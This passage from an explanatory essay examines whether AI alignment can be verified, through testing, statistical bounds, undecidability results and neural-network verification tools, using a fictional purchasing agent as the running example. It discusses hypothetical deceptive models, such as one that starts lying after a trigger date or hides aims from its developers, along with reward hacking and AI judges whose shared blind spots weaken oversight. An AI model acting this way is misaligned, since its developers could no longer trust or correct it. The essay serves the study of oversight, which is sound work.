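Here *C* is the lowest cost of obtaining one unit of evidence against every environment in which the opposite verdict would be correct. Let *g(a)* be the cost of action *a* in the real environment, *n(a)* the amount of that action the agent takes, and *dⱼ(a)* the average evidence against environment *j* from one observation after action *a*. This evidence is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Then *C* is the smallest possible value of Σ *g(a)n(a)*, subject to Σ *n(a)dⱼ(a)* ≥ 1 for every such environment *j*.

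For example, suppose only one environment requires the opposite verdict. An audit costs $50 and gives 0.5 units of evidence against it, while waiting a day costs $10 and gives 0.05 units. Evidence costs $100 a unit from audits and $200 from waiting, so *C* is the lower figure, $100. Reducing the error probability to 1% costs roughly $460, and each further tenfold reduction adds about $230. No finite budget reduces the error probability to zero. If no action provides evidence against an environment with the opposite verdict, *C* is infinite and certification is impossible.

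These results rest on strong assumptions. The proof that the agent can achieve the lowest cost requires that, for each pair of environments on the list, some action distinguishes them, and that every observation has a positive probability in every environment. The second requirement excludes a perfect audit, which could settle the matter at once. According to the preprint, the proof would work for any yes-or-no label, because it never uses the fact that the label concerns a representation. In principle, one could replace "adequate" with "aligned", but one would then have to list every system that the one under test might be, along with the probability of everything each could do.

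The preprint gives three conditions that are each sufficient for an agent to establish whether its representation is adequate:

- The environment is known. If the agent's developers know that the bank never refunds forged payments, they can calculate directly that the clerk's form is inadequate.
- The agent receives feedback on its losses and can estimate what other actions would have cost. A monthly fraud statement covers only the invoices it paid, so it would also need some estimate of the cost of refusing them.
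- The representation has no aliasing. If it keeps every history distinct, it loses nothing and is adequate by definition.

The author warns that these are "not a converse characterization", meaning that certification may be possible even if none of them holds. For example, the two companies might use different currencies, so the first entry would reveal which company the agent was working for. Feedback on losses also may not be enough if the agent cannot compare the actions it took with the ones it didn't.

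A certificate of adequacy would establish that the agent has the information it needs to choose the best action. It would not establish that the agent is aligned, because a misaligned agent could have the same information and choose a different action.

### Self-reports and shared blind spots

Mahran proves in his Corollary 14 that simply asking an agent what it can't distinguish won't directly reveal a blind spot. The agent computes its report from what it perceives, so it gives the same report for two inputs that it perceives as the same, and the report can't indicate that they differ. An honest agent that reads the clerk's form would describe the forged invoice exactly as it describes the genuine one.

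The corollary covers only inputs that the agent sees separately. Mahran notes that showing the agent both inputs at once creates a third input, which the result does not restrict. People often can't distinguish two similar shades of paint seen on different days but can when they see them side by side. An agent that had access to the full invoices but merged them in memory might also notice the difference if it saw them together, but an agent that received only the clerk's two identical entries would not.

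A self-report can still contain a useful general warning. In Study I, the model's lower confidence was a reasonable response to the missing event, even though it couldn't identify the event. If someone had told the purchasing agent that it never sees letterheads, it might report that. The warning would be true, but it would be the same for every invoice, so it wouldn't help anyone find the forged one.

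Claims of ability are easier to check. If the agent falsely claims that it can distinguish the two invoices, a tester who knows which is which can ask it to identify each one. It has to give the same answer both times, so one answer will be wrong.

Developers often use a second AI system to judge the first one's work, but the second may have the same blind spots. Mahran cites *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025), which found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. The paper introduces a metric called CAPA to compare models and draws on public records of how models answered individual benchmark questions.

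Mahran argues that a judge can't detect an error if it treats the wrong answer and the right one as the same. This would produce the pattern that Goel and colleagues found, but other causes might contribute. Zheng and colleagues (2023), whom Mahran also cites, found that AI judges are biased towards their own answers and towards longer ones. A judge might therefore favour a similar model partly because the model's writing style is familiar.

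Shared errors matter most when a developer relies on several judges to catch what one would miss. Suppose two judges each overlook 10% of forged invoices. Both will overlook the same forgery only 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they overlook exactly the same forgeries, in which case the second judge adds nothing. Sampling one judge several times doesn't help either when its errors come from a blind spot, because every sample shares that blind spot. In Heng's companion study, Haiku's answers were so uniform that a majority vote among copies of Haiku would probably have chosen the same wrong version.

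A different judge may notice different things. Mahran cites work by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which changing the judge could change a benchmark score for the same answers. Disagreement between two judges can show a human which cases to check. But if both judges work only from the clerk's form, they may disagree about a $1,200 entry when neither has evidence of whether the invoice was forged.

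## What a finite set of tests can settle

The supervisor can test the purchasing agent by sending it fifty forged invoices she wrote herself. If it refuses all fifty, she knows it doesn't pay every forgery, but it might still pay the fifty-first. Any finite list of passed tests is consistent with the rule she wants the agent to follow, and also with that rule plus an exception she hasn't tested.

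The philosopher Arvan (2025) uses this fact to argue that nobody can reliably align a large language model. His article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, is an opinion piece in *Scientific American* that presents the argument of his peer-reviewed paper in *AI & Society*. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. All the data from before that date fit both rules, so he concludes that no research could have shown which one the model had learned until it was too late. The date has passed without any AI system gaining such power, but the same argument can be made with a later date.

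Arvan adds that infinitely many misaligned rules always fit the same data. He concludes in the journal paper that misalignment is therefore vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence anyone collects.

### Why a clean record still counts

Arvan is right that data from before the date can't distinguish between the two rules, but for the same reason, they can't make the dishonest rule any more likely than it was at the start.

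Every general claim drawn from experience faces the same difficulty. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose puzzle the journal paper uses, coined the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. If that date is in the future, every green emerald examined so far is also grue. Geologists still reasonably expect the next one to be green. If untested exceptions ruled out reliable knowledge of AI systems, they would also rule it out for emeralds, bridges and medicines.

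The comparison is weak in one respect, because an emerald gains nothing by turning blue after the inspection, while a model may have a reason to hide aims its developers would object to, as Arvan points out. This is a much better argument for expecting an exception, but it depends on how likely models are to have such aims and to reason about hiding them, which we can't infer just from the fact that an exception would fit the data.

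The number of misaligned rules does not determine how likely misalignment is. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes a related argument, which it attributes to a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. The argument is that AI systems may well come to scheme against their developers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Turning such a count into a probability requires deciding how much weight each possibility gets, and infinitely many possibilities can have a small total weight.

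For example, suppose the supervisor starts out 50% confident that her agent will never pay a forgery. She gives a probability of 25% to an agent that starts paying them on day 1, 12.5% to one that starts on day 2, and so on, halving each time. The probabilities of these infinitely many misaligned agents add up to 50%. If a forgery arrives every day and the agent refuses all of them for ten days, she can rule out the first ten misaligned agents. The rest had a combined probability of about 0.05% at the start, so she should now be about 99.9% confident that the agent is aligned. Her confidence rose because the ten days ruled out those ten agents, even though they did nothing to distinguish the aligned agent from the one that starts on day 11.

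This works because she spread the exceptions over many dates, most of which soon pass. Suppose instead that she puts the whole 50% on an agent that will misbehave once it can approve payments above $1 million. If she never gives it that authority, her probability will still be 50% after it has handled small invoices for ten years. Arvan gives a similar case, in which no safety test has put a language model in actual control of critical infrastructure, so researchers have to extrapolate from simulations.

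The starting probabilities therefore matter a great deal. Simplicity is one reason to favour some rules over others, since a rule with an arbitrary date takes more information to specify than the same rule without one. But some misaligned rules are also simple. For example, the small model that Moya and colleagues trained learned to get only the last two digits right, which is simpler than doing the whole task.

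Knowledge of the training process might be a better guide. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that two neural networks can do equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that standard testing can't provide enough assurance for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems, and argues that alignment research needs to explain how structure in the data shapes structure in the trained model. A good explanation would give developers grounds for preferring one rule to another that fits the same tests. The paper doesn't show that such an explanation would favour the aligned rule.

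Arvan's claim that no research could separate the two rules is also stronger than his example supports. If a model will lie after a certain date, something in its present parameters must make it respond to that date. Researchers may be unable to find it, but the two models already differ before that date, even while they give the same answers.

### A barrier with a number attached

Agarwal turns the argument about untested cases into a theorem, which she calls the statistical barrier. According to the theorem, a verifier that is sound and finishes in polynomial time can't also be complete. Such a verifier has time for only finitely many tests. If an aligned and a misaligned system give the same answers to all of them, they fall in a mixed cell, and the verifier has to refuse both. Agarwal later combines this theorem with a separate limit on computation.

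The proof needs two systems that agree on every tested input but fall on opposite sides of the alignment cutoff. Agarwal assumes only that, for any finite set of inputs, some two systems agree on all of them and have different alignment scores. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, but it is still slightly too weak, because two systems can score 0.96 and 0.98 and both count as aligned. Agarwal takes the required pair as given. If we instead assume that such a pair exists for any finite set of inputs, the argument works for any verifier that has only query access.

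For her toy classifier, whose output switches from 0 to 1 at θ, she can construct the pair directly. A set of *n* tests divides the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps, so at least one gap has a width of 1/(*n* + 1) or more. Suppose the cutoff for alignment lies in the middle of that gap. Classifiers with θ in the lower half of the gap are then aligned and those with θ in the upper half are not, but they all give the same answers. A sound verifier must refuse them all, including aligned classifiers across a range of θ at least this wide:

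1 / (2(*n* + 1))

With nine tests, the formula gives 1/20, or 0.05. Agarwal places the tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and counts a classifier as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Every aligned classifier then answers 1 to all nine tests, but so does the misaligned one with θ = 0.06, so the verifier can't certify any classifier.

Testing the input 0.05 would almost solve the problem. The classifier with θ = 0.04 answers 1, and the one with θ = 0.06 answers 0. The test correctly sorts every other classifier except the one with θ = 0.05, which is aligned but answers 0. No finite set of tests can separate that classifier from all the misaligned ones, because some θ slightly above 0.05 will always lie below the next input tested, and the classifier with that θ will give the same answers. The theorem therefore still holds in this example, but there is only one aligned classifier that the tests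 can't verify, instead of all of them.

The bound is much larger because Agarwal fixes the tests first and then puts the cutoff where the tests perform worst. A company would normally decide what counts as aligned before it wrote the tests. She also states the bound for every deterministic verifier with *n* tests, but her proof leaves out tests that depend on earlier answers. A verifier could try 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range that contains θ. After nine tests that range is 1/512 wide. Wherever the cutoff lies, the verifier misses aligned classifiers across a range of less than 0.002, so the bound of 0.05 does not apply to it.

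The toy example also supports a barrier only for verifiers that have to rely on queries, since one that can read θ gets every case right, including θ = 0.05. The result still matters, though. The test at 0.05 is easy to choose because the classifier changes its answer at only one point and its alignment depends on where that point is. Nobody knows all the inputs at which a language model's behaviour changes, so its testers may know exactly what standard they want it to meet and still not know where to look for a violation. Letting the cutoff fall in the widest gap is a reasonable way to represent that ignorance, but it doesn't prove that the ignorance is permanent.

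### When a finite set of tests is enough

Finitely many tests can settle infinitely many cases if something else already limits what the system could be. Suppose a program calculates a late fee from the number of days a payment is overdue. If the formula is a polynomial of degree at most 2, testing three different delays determines the fee for every possible delay. If two such polynomials agree on all three tests, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most 2 that equals zero at three points, so it must be zero everywhere. More generally, *d* + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most *d*.

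The guarantee fails if the limit on the degree is wrong. If the supervisor tests delays of 0, 1 and 2 days, a program that adds *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) dollars to the correct charge passes all three tests but overcharges by $6 for a delay of 3 days. Language models aren't known to be low-degree polynomials, so this method can't certify them.

A finite set of tests can also be enough when a system's memory has a known limit. A finite-state machine is always in one of finitely many states, and its current state and next input determine both its output and its next state. Edward Moore showed in 1956 that no experiment can identify such a machine if it may have any number of states, because some different machine would have produced the same results. In 1978 Tsun Chow published a systematic way to choose a sufficient finite set of tests for software when the number of states has a known limit.

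The company's ideal purchasing agent needs only one state, because it pays genuine invoices and refuses forged ones whatever came before. Suppose the actual agent has at most three states and responds only to whether an invoice is genuine and to its own memory. Such an agent might pay a forgery only when two genuine invoices came just before it. Testing single invoices would miss this fault, but the supervisor can catch it by trying all eight sequences of three genuine or forged invoices, resetting the agent before each sequence. If the agent passes all eight, it will handle every longer sequence correctly.

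For this specification, trying every sequence whose length equals the maximum number of states is always enough. That takes about a million sequences for 20 states and about a trillion for 40. The number of tests in Chow's general method grows similarly with the number of states the system may have beyond those in the specification. The method also requires a reliable reset and a machine that always responds the same way to the same history.

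A language model with a fixed context window (the limit on how much text it can take into account at once) also has finitely many states in principle. But a window of only 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts, so a test suite covering them all would be finite but too large for anyone to run. To shorten it, developers would have to show that the model treats nearly all of those texts alike, which is itself a claim about inputs they haven't tested.

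### Testing what a system wants

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) limit the system's possible aims instead of its memory. They wanted a kind of driving test, with a few questions that would show whether any robot shared a person's values. In their model, the person has a reward function, which gives each situation a score, and a robot is aligned if its actions are always optimal by that score. They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses what is best by its own reward function, and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features.

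Suppose the only two features are paying a genuine invoice and paying a forged one. The company gives the first a positive weight and the second a negative weight, and refusing an invoice scores zero. The supervisor asks the purchasing agent whether it prefers paying a genuine invoice to refusing it, and whether it prefers refusing a forged invoice to paying it. If it truthfully answers yes to both, its weights have the right signs. Because nothing else affects its reward, it has no reason to treat the fifty-first forgery differently from the first fifty, and it will handle every invoice correctly.

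Brown and colleagues give a similar example in which a robot crosses an island on a grid. The person's reward is 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for blue water. Two questions are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. The first checks whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more white squares, and the second checks whether it would rather cross white squares than enter the water.

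In general, the paper's test is a list of inequalities. Let *w′* be the robot's weights, and let each row of a table Δ hold the difference in expected features between a best action, by the person's standard, and a worse one. The robot passes if every entry of Δ*w′* is greater than zero. The paper proves that every robot that passes is aligned, but an aligned robot can fail. For example, suppose a company doesn't mind whether its agent pays by cheque or by bank transfer. An agent that always uses transfers, but would rather refuse a genuine invoice than write a cheque, does nothing wrong but fails the test when asked to compare writing a cheque with refusing the invoice.

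Exact verification of a robot's alignment is possible if the tester can ask about the robot's weights, its rewards, how it values situations and actions, or which of two courses of action it prefers. It is impossible if the tester can only see which action the robot chooses, because the robot might choose differently the next time it faces the same situation. Two queries can provably verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same situations and reward function. However, each query must reveal everything the robot would do in one environment, and the tester must be able to design the environments freely.

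Approximate tests were also tried in a driving simulator. When a simulated person supplied the preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

None of these experiments involved language models, for which the assumptions are hard to establish. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption, though they note that a feature can be very complex and that a neural network can learn it. Developers would have to show that a language model consistently maximises some reward function and that their list of features is complete. If the purchasing agent also cared about payments to one particular supplier, the two questions about invoices in general would not reveal this. A language model can answer questions about its preferences, but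 its answers may not match its later behaviour.

### Failure rates instead of guarantees

The supervisor can make a weaker claim without knowing anything about how the agent works. Suppose she picks *n* invoices at random from those it has to handle, and it handles them all correctly. If it fails on a proportion *p* of invoices, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 3/*n*. This means that if the rate were higher, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being that reliable, which would also depend on how likely she thought each failure rate was beforehand.

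If a tester checks an agent on 3,000 invoices and finds no failures, her upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%, or about 1,000 mishandled invoices in a million. To bring the limit down to one failure per million, she would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and no finite number of tests would bring it to zero.

An overall failure rate can also hide a high failure rate on the invoices that matter most. If 1% of invoices are forged, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 forgeries. Even if the agent refuses all 30, it could still pay nearly 10% of forgeries in general, or about 1,000 of the 10,000 in a million invoices. If she tests 3,000 forgeries instead and the agent refuses them all, that upper limit falls to about 10 forgeries paid per million invoices. She would still need to test genuine invoices separately to find out whether the agent pays them.

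The calculation applies to language models as well as to simple programs, but it assumes that the tests and the later uses come from the same distribution. If forgers find a new technique next year, this year's sample doesn't cover it. The sample also doesn't cover an agent that starts to lie on a certain date, because the date is part of the situation and every test came before it. The tests must be independent, since fifty copies of one forgery provide little more information than one copy. The agent must also stay the same and must not respond to signs of testing.

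Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in this statistical category, including benchmark scores and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to all of them. Red-teamers choose tests that seem likely to cause trouble, so a clean result may be stronger evidence than the same result on random inputs, but it doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. Agarwal also notes that evaluators have no true alignment scores to check their results against. The supervisor knows which invoices she forged, but someone judging whether a model gave honest advice may be less sure of the right answer, and any failure they don't recognise will count as a success.

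### Rare and costly cases

Random testing is least useful for failures that are both rare and very harmful. Suppose one invoice in a million contains an instruction that would make a misaligned agent empty the company's bank account. A random sample of 3,000 invoices has about a 0.3% chance of including one. The supervisor would need about 3 million invoices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

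In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result about people and AI systems that exchange messages until they roughly agree on how to score a task. Each participant starts with its own probabilities for the task's *D* possible states. Participants with limited computing power can't calculate one another's expectations exactly, so in Nayebi's model they estimate them from random samples.

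Nayebi's Proposition 5 shows that for any sampling-tree protocol, there is a task on which two participants' initial probabilities differ by at least ν and the protocol has to draw on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. The difference may lie in a rare state, which too few samples are likely to miss. Nayebi also considers a "needle" case in which ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, D, so the number of samples grows like *e*ᴰ. For 20 states, *e*ᴰ is about 485 million, and for 40 it is more than 10¹⁷.

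Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" when the number of states is large and samples are finite. The proposition doesn't establish that much. It covers only one family of protocols and a task constructed to be hard for them. It gives the number of samples needed to estimate beliefs, but doesn't show that every system trained on too few samples will exploit the states missing from them. For example, an agent that has never seen the account-emptying instruction might still refuse to follow it.

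His practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger conclusion. He recommends concentrating oversight on the parts of a task where safety matters most, instead of spreading it evenly. For example, the supervisor could test 3,000 forgeries instead of 3,000 ordinary invoices. If she thinks of the account-emptying instruction, she can write it into a test invoice rather than wait for one to turn up in a million. But this helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of, and some of those are too risky to stage. Testers can simulate control of a power grid, for instance, but the result is informative only if the system behaves in the simulation as it would on the real grid.

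## What formal proof can guarantee

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Suppose the supervisor obtains the purchasing agent's complete code and finds that every payment passes through a line that blocks amounts above $10,000. She can then prove, without testing the agent on any invoices, that it never makes a larger payment. Proving that it refuses every forged invoice would be much harder, because she would have to work out what the code does with every possible one.

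### Rice's theorem

The best-known limit on checking what a program does comes from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's answers to its inputs, such as paying every genuine invoice and refusing every forged one. It doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines. If some programs have a property of the first kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

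The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm *H* could always do this. Someone could then write a program *D* that takes the text of a program, uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, *D* would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so *H* can't exist.

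Now suppose a verifier *V* could always determine whether a purchasing agent is aligned. Let *A* be an aligned agent, and let *M* be any program and *i* any input to it. Build a new agent *N* that does the following when an invoice arrives:

1. It runs *M* on *i* and discards the result.
2. It handles the invoice exactly as *A* would.

If *M* stops on *i*, then *N* gives the same answers as *A* and is aligned. If *M* never stops, *N* never reaches the invoice, so it pays no genuine invoices and is misaligned. We could therefore use *V*'s verdict on *N* to determine whether *M* stops on *i*. No algorithm can determine this for every *M* and *i*, so *V* can't exist.

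This version works for any property that a permanently silent program lacks. A silent program has some properties, such as never paying a forged invoice. For these, the proof replaces *A* with an agent that lacks the property, such as one that pays forged invoices, and *N* then has the property if and only if *M* never stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI systems and sketches a similar proof. The sketch covers only properties that a silent program lacks, but replacing *A* in the same way fixes this.

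Suppose, for example, that *M* searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, is that no such number exists. The agent *N* is aligned if and only if the conjecture is false, so a verifier that was right about every agent would have to settle it. A company can avoid this problem by refusing to buy an agent that runs such a search before reading invoices.

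### One program and its proof

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it still allows a proof about one program, such as a particular sorting algorithm or the agent with the $10,000 block. A programmer can also write a program together with its proof and give both to the buyer, who uses a simple checker to confirm each step of the proof. The checker is sound if it certifies only programs with valid proofs. It isn't complete, because it rejects an aligned program whose author hasn't found a proof, but the buyer can buy a different program.

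Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in *PNAS Nexus*, they claim to prove that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general AI systems. Their argument relies on the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In an earlier preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), the same team argued informally that a general AI system will encounter such statements, will have to make decisions without a proof, and may therefore behave unpredictably. They also argued that any system of controls added on top would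 be incomplete.

A system can be unpredictable in some respects and still meet its alignment property. Suppose a purchasing agent can run any computation, but a separate program releases money only for invoices that a human has signed. Nobody can predict in general which of the agent's computations will finish, yet it never pays an unsigned invoice. A reduction from the halting problem shows that no method classifies every system correctly, but it leaves open whether a particular general system is aligned and whether someone can prove it. The article's experiments don't address this question, because they measured how language models' opinions shifted during ethical debates.

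Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build systems whose alignment follows from their design. They would start with a finite set of components already proven to be aligned, and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. Every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems.

Melo and colleagues' main example of a property that is preserved when components are combined is always finishing. Each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers does too. Alignment is harder to preserve. One component might correctly read the supplier's name on an invoice, and another might correctly pay any supplier on the approved list, but together they would pay a forged invoice in an approved supplier's name. The paper doesn't identify a set of operations that would preserve alignment in general.

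They also propose a more practical approach, an output filter. A judge function takes an input and a proposed output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The system checks each output with the judge before releasing it, and replaces a rejected output with one the judge is known to accept. As long as the model and the judge always finish running, the combined system gives an output the judge accepts for every input, however badly the model behaves. The supervisor's $10,000 block is a filter of this kind. But to block every forgery, the company would need a judge that detects every forgery, and with such a judge it would have little need to verify the agent. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

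The filter works only on a model that finishes, so Melo and colleagues recommend designing every AI system to stop after finitely many steps. They add that this would make its other properties decidable, meaning that an algorithm could always determine whether the system has them. That is true only if there is also a fixed limit on the inputs or on the running time. Consider an agent that, on receiving invoice number *n*, runs some program for *n* steps and pays a forgery only if the program has stopped by then. The agent finishes with every invoice, but determining whether it will ever pay a forgery is equivalent to the halting problem. With a fixed limit on running time, a verifier could in principle check every possible run. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit, but a computer that performs a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to complete a single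 run of that length.

### Finite systems

Today's language models have a fixed context window and limited numerical precision, so they have only finitely many possible inputs. Agarwal therefore accepts that the strict form of Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them. A verifier could in principle run the model on every input, but there are far too many to do this in practice.

A proof can cover every case without checking each one, so the number of cases doesn't by itself determine how hard a property is to prove. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint, uses chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, to illustrate how a finite problem can be intractable. But some facts about all those positions are easy to prove. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, because every diagonal move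 keeps it on the same colour.

The preprint also tries to extend the impossibility to finite systems, using Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is a standard formal language for statements about objects and their relations, and a finite structure could be a configuration of computer hardware.

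The proof represents the run of a program as a finite grid, with time along one side and memory along the other. For any program, one can write a sentence describing such a grid that is true in some finite structure exactly if the program stops. The sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly if the program never stops. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually identify every program that never stops. Running a program identifies it if it stops, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

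As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a procedure that handles every sentence. Particular sentences may still have proofs that cover structures of every size, just as the argument about the bishop works on a board of any size. The preprint accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether a property holds in one fixed finite structure. That may be enough for a company that runs one agent on known hardware. The author replies to Melo and colleagues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs a guarantee across all finite configurations because it could modify itself into any of them. That reply doesn't apply to a system whose code stays fixed.

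### Why neural networks are hard to check

For neural networks, a more relevant limit is the time a proof may take. Many networks are made of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical verification question is whether any input within stated limits produces a forbidden output. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented a program for answering such questions and proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed bad input by running the network, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

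One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has *m* clauses, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes them all true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this expression equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false:

1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*))

A network can add up these expressions for all the clauses. Its inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so for each variable *x* it subtracts *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. No clause can contribute more than 1, so the output reaches *m* exactly when every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A fast method for checking whether a network's output can reach a given value, if it worked for every network, would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method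 exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains how the difficulty arises in practice. Each ReLU is either active or inactive. Once a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network becomes linear and easy to check, but *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Reluplex delays splitting the problem into these cases as long as it can, which often helps a great deal, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

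Interval bound propagation, which takes less computation, calculates a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Suppose a network computes 1 + ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), and its output must stay at or above 0.5 for every *x* from 0 to 1. The output is always 1, but the method treats the two ReLUs as unrelated values between 0 and 1, so it calculates a lower bound of 0 and can't certify the network. If it handles *x* from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 separately, the lower bound is 0.5 in both halves, and it can certify the network. Many current tools alternate between calculating bounds and splitting the problem.

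Agarwal tried interval bounds, without splitting, on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs that she had trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but its lower bound for the whole square was only 0.0002. She presents this as confirmation that verification has to fail somewhere, but a more exact method could easily handle a network this small. Each ReLU switches between active and inactive along at most one line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and a computer can check all the corners almost instantly. That check might show that the network fails, since its accuracy on a grid of points was 95%.

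### What current tools attempt

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later there were 11 teams, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 individual problems, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The networks vary enormously in size:

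| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a controller | 275 | 6 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Recognising images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generating images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 |

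The table gives the sizes of the networks the organisers set as problems. A tool that runs out of time scores nothing, so the last row doesn't mean anyone verified a network of 138 million parameters on every problem. Parameter counts can also mislead, since the largest image generator in the table has 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary.

The properties are also narrow. A common one is local robustness, which means that the network gives an image the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. A proof covers infinitely many altered images, but it doesn't show whether the label is right or what happens after a larger change. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody has translated "gives honest advice" into a condition on their inputs and outputs that a verification tool could check.

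AI may make the tools easier to build. A two-person team used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to build vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026, in two months. But better tools still face the worst-case growth in the number of cases, and they can make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one.

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that a company runs. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Rounding can push an output that is just within the allowed limits outside them. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026 but acknowledge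 that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

### The trilemma

Agarwal applies these results to alignment in a theorem she calls the semantic barrier. According to the theorem, no sound and complete verifier can always finish in polynomial time. The theorem assumes P ≠ NP for ReLU networks and follows from Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program. Together with her theorem about finite tests, it gives a trilemma in which a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Interval methods are sound and fast but leave some cases undecided. Certifying everything is fast and complete but not sound.

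The semantic barrier is too broad as she states it, because it covers any alignment property that some networks have and others lack. One such property is giving a positive output when every input is zero, which a verifier can check by running the network once. Rice's theorem covers every property of this general kind, but the result about ReLU networks does not. Anyone applying the ReLU result to an alignment property has to show that the property is one of those that are hard to verify.

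Agarwal also argues that her two barriers are independent, so that the limit on tests would remain even if P = NP. This is true for a verifier that can only query the network. But if P = NP, a verifier that reads the network's parameters could answer the ReLU question exactly in polynomial time without using test inputs, so neither barrier would apply to it.

*The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* derives a similar trilemma for finite systems. It assumes that alignment specifications need a logic powerful enough to express any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Some specifications may need such a logic, but the $10,000 limit doesn't. The preprint adds that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications take at least exponential time to check. That doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial time, and many rates of growth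 lie between polynomial and exponential.

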